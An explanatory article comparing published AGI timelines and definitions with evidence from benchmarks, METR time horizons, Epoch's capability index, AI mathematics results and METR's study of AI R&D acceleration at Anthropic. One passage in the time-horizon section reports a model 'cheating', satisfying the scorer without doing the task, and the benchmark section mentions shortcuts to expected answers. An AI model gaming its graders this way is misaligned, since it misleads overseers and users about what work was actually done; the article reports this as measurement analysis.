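# How to weigh forecasts of general AI against what present systems can do

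## What a forecast of general AI predicts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most or all intellectual work. Researchers, companies and forecasters use the term for different things, and there is no agreed test for whether a system qualifies. A forecast of when AGI will arrive is called a timeline. Properly stated, a timeline is a probability distribution over many dates, although the press usually reports a single year.

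In late 2026, those single-year forecasts ranged from 2027 to the end of the century. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can take over AI research to arrive in 2027. In October, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said AGI was two to three years away, according to the Free Press Journal (2026). Early in the year, users of the forecasting site Metaculus forecast about 2033, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave 2050. In its latest survey of published AI researchers, AI Impacts got 2042 from one question and 2098 from another,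 according to the Hungarian outlet Portfolio (2026).

These forecasters could all see much the same systems. Their forecasts differ partly because they are predicting dates for different events, and partly because they disagree about AI. Sarma and colleagues conclude that loose definitions explain only some of the spread, because people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still come to very different conclusions. In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, used the AI Futures Project's definition and much the same evidence, and put the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%. Ramez Naam reads the evidence very differently. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the tasks AI can handle in real research are much shorter than benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and the forecasts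 built on them imply.

### How present systems are made and used

The systems in question are mostly large language models. Each is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Developers start with pretraining, in which a program feeds the network an enormous amount of text cut into short pieces called tokens. At each position the network gives a probability to every possible next token, and the program adjusts the weights to lower the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The weights come to encode whatever regularities help with the prediction, such as those of grammar or chemistry, without anyone writing them in. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scorer grades each attempt, and the program adjusts the weights to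 make the better attempts more likely. The scorer can be a software test, a known answer, a human rater or another model. The method works most readily where success is easy to check, so forecasters argue about how far skill gained in mathematics and coding carries over to other work.

Using more computation after training also tends to improve a model's results on hard problems, without changing its weights. A developer can let the model write out long working before it answers, or draw many answers and keep the best one. To make an agent, the developer runs the model in a loop. The model issues a command, ordinary software carries it out in a code editor or a browser, and the result comes back as new input, until the task ends. AI companies now use such agents on their own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites public evidence that AI writes most of the research code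 at these companies, generates and filters pretraining data, and supplies the reward signal in later training. By November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, though this measures effort, not results. Yet GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). How close such systems look to AGI depends a good deal on which jobs a forecast counts.

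### The events behind the dates

The wording of AI Impacts' two targets comes from its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The other targets in the table come from the groups and people already named.

| Target | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), AI Impacts | "Unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Respondents set aside any advantage of simply being human, such as eligibility for a jury. |
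| Full automation of labour, AI Impacts | For any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | More than half the panel agrees that a commercially available system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. |
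| Weakly general AI, Metaculus | One publicly announced system passes a text-based Turing test (judges try to tell it from a person), scores 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns, reaches the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, and explores the whole of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. |
| General AI, Metaculus | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and audio, assembles a complex model car by robot, averages 90% on a broad set of exam questions with at least 75% in each subject, and solves 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first try. |
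| Automated coder, AI Futures Project | AI takes over all the coding work of a company that is trying to build AGI. |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather dismiss its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), Lifland and colleagues | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and can automate all white-collar work. |
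| AGI, Hassabis | A system has the full range of human cognitive abilities. |

HLMI covers physical work, since "every task" includes plumbing and surgery. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI excludes physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a human worker, while HLMI must cost less. HLMI is much harder to achieve on both counts, but the AI Impacts survey gives it an earlier date than the Institute's panel gives AGI. A footnote to the Institute's page also sets a different threshold for its AGI, "top human performance" instead of the 90th percentile.

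Metaculus chose tests that a stranger could check, but this made them less relevant. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the general-AI question may be too strict, because robotics lags behind and a system could do remote office work long before it could assemble a model car. The question may also be too lenient, because its criteria don't test work over long periods or new scientific insight. A system could meet them and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

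The AI Futures Project forecasts several levels of AI capability, and only the highest is AGI in the ordinary sense. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI. SAR could come much earlier, for reasons given in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*: AI research is digital, has many clear measures of success, and is the field on which AI companies have the best data. Mowshowitz expects the gap to be short, since whoever has a SAR can use it to build better AI, but that is a further forecast, and a contested one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated how likely it was that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and skilled generalist forecasters 8%.

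Hassabis's usage is harder to tie to a test, but he has proposed training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Few people could pass that test, so it demands far more than "human-level" suggests. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, has proposed a lower standard called "minimal AGI", meaning an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do.

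If general AI is defined loosely enough, a forecast can place its arrival in the past. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), on the Romanian site Playtech, describes an October poll by Cybernews in which 22.3% of 103 researchers said that AGI already exists. The pollsters defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Answers from about 23 people in an online poll prove little about the field, but they are not absurd under that definition.

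### Capability, use and social effect

Under any of these definitions, forecasts can also differ in which event they date. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when productivity, jobs or security measurably change. Computer scientists mostly date the capability, and economists mostly date the effects, so forecasts of AGI by 2030 and of no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

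HLMI and SAR concern capability. The Institute counts a system as AGI only if it is on sale. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, so it concerns social effects. People disagree about how much time separates these stages. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. These cases don't settle the question, because signing up for a chatbot is a far smaller change than rebuilding a factory around a new source of power.

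### Distributions, medians and conditions

A full forecast gives, for each year, the probability that the event will have happened by the end of that year. The median date is the year in which this probability reaches 50%. A person with a median of 2035 may still see a 10% chance that the event happens by 2028 and a 10% chance that it happens after 2080. For many purposes, these early and late possibilities matter more than the median.

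Many published dates are also conditional: they hold only if something else is true. The Forecasting Research Institute asked first for the probability that its panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year, supposing that this happens. The median expert answered 80% to the first question and 2050 to the second. To get the plain chance by 2050, multiply:

P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, given before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

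So the panel's "2050" corresponds to about a 40% chance by that year. Its conditional 25% and 75% points, 2039 and 2065, correspond to unconditional chances of roughly 20% and 60%. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is in about 2057 if we interpolate linearly between the published points.

The calculation is approximate, because the product of a panel's median answers can differ from the median of the panellists' own products. For example, three panellists might give AGI a 95%, 80% and 30% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50%, 90% and 20% chance of arriving by 2050. The median answers are 80% and 50%, with a product of 40%. But the panellists' own chances for 2050 are 47.5%, 72% and 6%, with a median of 47.5%. An exact figure requires both answers from each panellist.

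Other conditions are easier to miss. Lifland and colleagues expect SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and AI Impacts told respondents to assume that human science continues without major disruption. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance in 2027 if nobody slows down, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out for that year. The unconditional chance is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, which is below even although the forecaster's view of the technology is the same.

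### Why one survey gives both 2042 and 2098

In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, published in September 2026, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042 and of full automation of labour by 2098. Taken literally, these dates are in the wrong order. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent need have contradicted himself, but groups drawn from the same population should not give dates 56 years apart for nearly the same event.

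Full automation is defined by what machines "could be built" to do, so, like HLMI, it concerns the technology rather than its use. Sarma and colleagues describe it as requiring economic deployment, which the wording does not support. Respondents may still have drifted towards dating its use, which might explain why the two forecasts differ. "Task" brings to mind something that a benchmark might contain, while "occupation" brings to mind a judge or a nurse, with legal duties and the trust of other people. In its summary of the 2023 wave, AI Impacts quotes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" beside HLMI only. Anyone who answered the question on full automation without that instruction, or forgot it, could easily have estimated when machines would actually replace people in the last occupation.

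The method of combining answers may widen the gap further. In 2023 half the respondents gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and the other half gave years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with a long right-hand tail, to each person's three answers, averages the curves, and takes the year in which the average reaches 50%. If a respondent gives full automation a 30% chance within 40 years, the probabilities for all later years come from the shape of the fitted curve. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. The 2023 results are consistent with the method widening the gap. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation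 by 2037, a difference of ten years, but the 50% dates are 2047 and 2116, a difference of 69 years. However, real doubt about automating the last few occupations would produce the same pattern.

According to Portfolio, the survey team considers the reason for the gap unclear, but thinks the definitions and the way of asking may each contribute. Sarma and colleagues report that changing the framing within a single definition moves such estimates by ten to fifteen years. That is too little to explain the 56-year gap, which has narrowed from about 104 years in the 2022 survey. Until someone explains the rest, a writer who quotes 2042 as the researchers' date for human-level AI should also give 2098.

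### Before comparing two dates

The AI Futures Project's 2027 and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 are forecasts of different events. The 2027 date is for SAR. The closer match to the Institute's AGI is TED-AI, which Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Neither target includes physical work. TED-AI sets a higher standard of skill, that of the best experts rather than the 90th percentile. The Institute's definition adds a limit on cost, a system on sale and the agreement of a panel, any of which could make its date later.

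Forecasts must also give the same quantity before they can be compared. A median can't be compared directly with a range of probabilities, but the panel's answers convert to roughly a 20% chance by 2039 once the condition about 2100 is removed. When each forecast was made matters too. The panel answered in April and May 2026, while the AI Futures Project wrote in November, after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. If a forecaster's predicted date has changed, it helps to check whether their definition of AGI has changed too, because *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* warns that individuals often use different definitions at different times.

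In this case, the checks don't resolve most of the disagreement. One group gives at least a 35% chance that an event demanding more skill will happen by the end of 2027, while the other gives about a 20% chance that one demanding less skill will happen by 2039. The newer evidence and the panel's extra requirements may explain part of this gap of more than a decade, but it probably also reflects different beliefs about what present systems can do and how fast they are improving.

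## Reading test scores of present systems

A benchmark score is the share of tasks a model gets right under particular conditions. To judge ability from a score, a reader needs to know what the tasks were, what software and how much computation the model could use, how the examiners marked the answers, and how closely the tasks resemble the work in question. Any of these can matter more than whether the model belongs to a newer generation.

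### How long the hardest benchmarks lasted

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems published by the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch had corrected the set in June 2026 and cut it to 43 problems, so the two scores come from slightly different tests. The corrections may have made some problems easier to get right, but they can't explain a rise from two or three solved problems to all 43.

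Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster. The benchmark consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. On 3 September the foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

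Both scores come from the same model, Astra, run with different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model the state of the game and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which favours no company's models. It scored 99.9% with the foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing context, the material a model has in view at any moment. As a long game fills that space, the software has to keep some of the history and drop or condense the rest. The 37-point difference between the harnesses is larger than the gap between Astra and Opus 5. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The 99.9% figure is the better guide to what OpenAI could get out of Astra on such games, since OpenAI is free to use its own tools.

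Such rapid collapses are normal. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out, scores on a fixed benchmark usually follow an S-shaped curve, because the easy and hard questions are closer in difficulty than the designers think. A model line that improves steadily will score near zero for a long time, then climb quickly, then stop near the top, so neither the slow start nor the fast middle is good evidence about whether progress is speeding up. Once scores flatten near the top, they no longer show progress. On ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test in the series, Opus 5 and Astra were one point apart, at 97.5% and 98.5%. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that each replacement benchmark has its own scale, so nobody can draw a single trend line through the old and new scores.

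### METR's time horizon, step by step

METR put tasks from different tests on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) combines three sets of tasks. One has 66 single steps of software work that each take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and another, RE-Bench, has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The third, HCAST, has longer and more varied software tasks. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes one of these, in which a program must match payments from different time zones and in different currencies without counting any twice. Experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes to write it.

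METR timed people with the relevant expertise and had each model attempt the same tasks. It then had, for each model, a success rate and a human time for every task. To these it fitted a logistic curve, in which the chance of success falls smoothly as the logarithm of the task's length rises:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is *h*, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*.

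Two published points determine the curve. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at 16 hours or more for 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes for 80%. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so (16/3.1)^β = 4, and β = ln 4 / ln 5.16, or about 0.845. On a 40-hour task, the odds are (16/40)^0.845, or about 0.46 to 1, and the chance of success is 0.46/1.46, or about 32%. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of this table.

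| Time the task takes a skilled person | Chance of success on the curve |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 99% |
| 29 minutes | 95% |
| 3 hours 6 minutes | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 32% |
| 160 hours | 13% |

So if the curve holds that far out, an employer could trust a "16-hour" model to succeed 95% of the time on tasks of about half an hour. Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, explains that METR uses a 50% success rate mainly because its estimates are most precise in the middle of the range. He also reports METR's rule of thumb that when a model succeeds half the time on a set of tasks, it always solves about a third of them, sometimes solves another third, and never solves the rest. Extra attempts help with the tasks it sometimes solves, if someone can recognise a good result, but not with those it always fails.

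### Why values above 16 hours are doubtful

To place the curve, METR needs both tasks that a model passes and tasks that it fails. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and by then the best models were passing many of the longest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was twice that of the previous leader, but the interval was too wide to show whether progress had sped up. METR later said that its suite could not give reliable values above 16 hours. The last two rows of the table therefore extend the curve to task lengths for which METR had very little evidence.

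In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that Mythos had exhausted the suite only at the 50% level, and that plenty of room remained at 80% or 95%. He is right about the 80% horizon. At about three hours, it was well within the range of the tasks, and it was the better figure to watch in mid-2026. A 95% horizon means little unless the suite has very few errors, because a few broken tasks or badly marked answers can make up much of the failure rate.

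When so few tasks determine the result, a scoring decision can change it greatly. In June 2026, METR's 50% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Cheating here means satisfying the scorer without doing the task as intended. METR did not regard either figure as robust. A customer who wanted the work done would count a cheated attempt as a failure, but cheating doesn't prove that the model couldn't have done the task honestly.

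Estimates can change with the tasks used, even without cheating. In AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode, METR's David Rein discusses a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR (2026) then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger suite of tasks, and the figure for Opus 4.5 rose to 5 hours 20 minutes. A change of that size is harmless, and most of the new values lay within the old confidence intervals.

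In November METR published a larger revision, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal, relying on a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR estimated the lengths of the added tasks. If it overestimated them all by a factor of two, a horizon in that range is about twice as long as it should be.

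The models did worse on open-ended tasks. METR had them design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results cover only a few task types, but the original suite could not have produced this kind of evidence.

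The conditions a model works under change its time horizon as much as they changed the ARC score. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests Astra on a different suite without letting it write out its reasoning before it answers. Its 50% horizon there is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour because Astra is close to the ceiling of that suite too. It did much better than earlier models on puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

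### What an hour on METR's scale means

More fundamentally, Marcus thinks it a mistake to measure difficulty by the time people take. A person can watch a new two-hour film and discuss it sensibly in little over two hours, but METR's results don't show that a model with a 16-hour horizon can do the same. In defence of this measure, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary of the original paper, reports that human time strongly predicts whether a model succeeds. That justifies using time to rank the tasks in the suite, which are almost all software tasks, but not applying the 16-hour figure to films or management.

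The people METR timed were also new to the code they worked on. A company would give the job to someone who already knew the code, and Wiblin thinks such a person might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. At that rate, a 16-hour task in METR's suite would take an experienced employee about an hour and a half. Nathan Witkin also objects, in *Against the METR graph*, that the sample was very small and drawn from METR's own contacts. A few unusually slow or fast workers could therefore shift the whole scale, but they would shift it equally for every model, so the doubling time would change little.

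Witkin also cites METR's own account of how its tasks differ from real ones. A program can score every answer, no other agents are involved, few tasks require careful use of a scarce resource, and few penalize a single mistake. All four differences make the tasks easier than ordinary work of the same length. But Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. A model that could not do long, clean software tasks would be unlikely to manage long, messy ones, and the lengthening horizon shows that this obstacle is disappearing.

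### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI deals with saturation by combining many benchmarks, about 40 according to Wiblin, into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method resembles the one examiners use when different students have sat different papers. Each model gets a capability *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The model's predicted score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

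A program then searches for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the recorded scores. A model that scores well on difficult benchmarks gets a high *C*, and a benchmark on which only strong models do well gets a high *D*. Old and new models can be compared even if they weren't given the same tests, provided a chain of overlapping tests connects them. The scale can therefore continue after any one benchmark saturates, as long as someone keeps adding harder ones.

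METR uses the same S-shaped curve, but takes a task's difficulty from human working time, while Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores. An ECI value therefore has no human equivalent. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, but we can't tell from these scores how far either model was from matching a competent lawyer.

In Epoch's data to September 2026, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Wiblin puts the pace since then at two to three times that of 2022 to 2024. An earlier Epoch analysis, with the break in April 2024, found it about 90% faster. Wiblin accepts that the size of the acceleration depends on how one divides the data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR based its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in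 speed on the company's own version of the index, where scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Naam mentions a rule of thumb that, among the models METR tested, each doubling of the 80% horizon went with about five more ECI points. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's own figure of about four months. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule comes from METR's results.

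Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, unlike the Celsius scale, on which one degree is always the same difference in temperature. If he is right, ECI can show that one model is better than another, but the claim that progress has doubled in speed depends partly on how Epoch chose to draw the scale. The choice of tests also matters. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on ECI but was three points behind it on the index published by Artificial Analysis, another company that combines benchmarks.

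OpenAI has proposed measuring models by the average of −log *p* that pretraining lowers, calculated on text held back from training, instead of by exam questions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers this measure useful but incomplete, because it leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining and is hard to compare between companies that split text into tokens differently. OpenAI's own figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, so anyone who relied on this measure alone would have missed most of the progress in between.

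### Results in mathematics

Solving a famous open problem avoids several weaknesses of benchmarks, since there is no answer to memorise and no designer to misjudge the difficulty. Early claims were modest. In The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reports that GPT-5 solved one open problem using techniques from another area of algebraic geometry. Peer review was pending at the time.

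In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a Millennium Prize Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The seven Millennium problems each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. By late November the proof appeared correct to mathematicians, but they had not fully vetted it, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* describes the result more cautiously as part of a solution, and reports that the effort used 10,000 AI systems and cost $15 million.

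On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by the same model, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many of them include proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so the number of correct theorems may be lower than 722.

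The best-verified and most famous claim is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed the proof with an internal version of Claude and released it in Lean on 20 November. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that a Lean proof can still mislead if its author has stated the wrong theorem or added a hidden assumption. A day later, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that before certifying it, they ran several independent checkers on an inert copy, to guard against malicious code in the original. Two of the checkers come with formal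 proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument.

The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a proof of the generalised version, which covers a wider family of functions, but the joint statement does not mention that proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute had not decided in December whether to award its prize, and that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understood the proof. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17 million lines of code to 76,000, so people may understand it sooner than its original length suggested.

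The Riemann result makes it hard to maintain that these systems only rearrange what people already know, but it is limited evidence of general ability. Anthropic has not said how many other problems its models attempted and failed, which a benchmark would have counted. The result was also a joint effort. Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach over about six weeks, although Claude made advances that went beyond his own command of the mathematics. Formal mathematics also suits these systems unusually well, because a machine can check with certainty whether an argument is correct.

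### How scores mislead in both directions

A model's score can overstate its ability if its training data included the answers. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems, and found that the training data for leading models included some of the problems. METR tries to prevent such contamination by keeping most of its tasks unpublished.

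The same audit found errors that lower scores. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that models most often failed and found that the tests rejected correct solutions to at least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole set. A flawless programmer who had never seen the test might therefore have scored only about 84%. A model that scores much higher may have memorized what the tests accept. Epoch addressed errors in 42% of the problems in another benchmark, FrontierMath, and its later reviews found severe issues in several common benchmarks, as Mowshowitz notes.

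A test can also measure something other than what its name suggests. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark is meant to measure judgement about which AI safety research is worth doing. According to Mowshowitz, with a shortcut models could use to find the expected answer removed, scores decline from one generation of models to the next, and some fall below chance. It's impossible to tell from the scores alone whether newer models have worse judgement or simply disagree with the people who wrote the answers.

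The amount a tester spends can make a model look better or worse. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had already competed for nearly two years. METR estimated that people needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain, then calculated the budget at which a model and a person would achieve the same improvement. The model was the better buy below that budget, and the person was above it. The break-even budget ranged from zero to $3,300, depending on the model. GPT-5's apparent gains turned out to be noise, while Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real improvement of about 1.5%. A low-budget test would have made the models look better here, because they compared best with people when little was spent. It would have made them look worse on the fluid equations,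 because few testers would have spent $15 million on a single problem.

The hardest bias to correct is in the choice of tasks. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that a program can mark, because expert marking is slow and expensive. Developers train their models by reinforcement learning on the same kinds of task for the same reason, so the tests concentrate on what the models practise most. AI companies also have commercial reasons to put more effort into coding than into any other skill. A rising score can be genuine and still overstate how quickly other abilities are improving. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, although that was double the rate in March.

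## Checking how present systems do in real work

AI companies use their own models in their research every day, so their records contain many tasks that nobody chose for being easy to grade. By November 2026 OpenAI and Google had published success rates for this work, and Anthropic had let outsiders examine its internal data. These records are closer than benchmarks to the jobs that AGI forecasts cover, but they are harder to check because the companies own them and decide what the public sees.

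### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mother Jones reports that four researchers worked on it for eleven weeks. They wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to hold progress back. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors) gives METR's list of the material it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, records of gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and spending on agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, though not about the most sensitive topics.

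METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. According to the German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR's researchers still disagree, and they say a marked acceleration would be surprising because research brings diminishing returns and progress depends on growing amounts of compute. Some other input would therefore have to grow remarkably to double the pace.

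The main published evidence is the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports a recent trend of about 29 points a year, so the earlier trend must have been about 15.

That ratio depends a good deal on which models it includes. Anthropic published 1.7 in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it added unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Three of these had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. With public models alone, one can still argue that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise rose at their old pace. METR's data count against a jump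 alone, but when dprkay redrew the chart, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted well.

METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when it varied its analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The main estimate's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the noise within one analysis, so it makes the low end look firmer than it is.

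### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious explanation for the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, and thinks other causes probably mattered a great deal when it began in late 2025.

Even if both of METR's central estimates are right, AI alone has not doubled Anthropic's pace of progress. If the old pace was 1, the new pace is *g*, and AI supplies 80% of the increase, then the pace without AI would be 1 + 0.2(*g* − 1), and AI multiplies that pace by *g* / (1 + 0.2(*g* − 1)).

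| Overall pace compared with the past | Pace without AI's contribution | Factor due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still in use in November 2026. Progress across the industry roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when companies began training models to reason by large-scale reinforcement learning. That acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic may have benefited from the same training method a year later.

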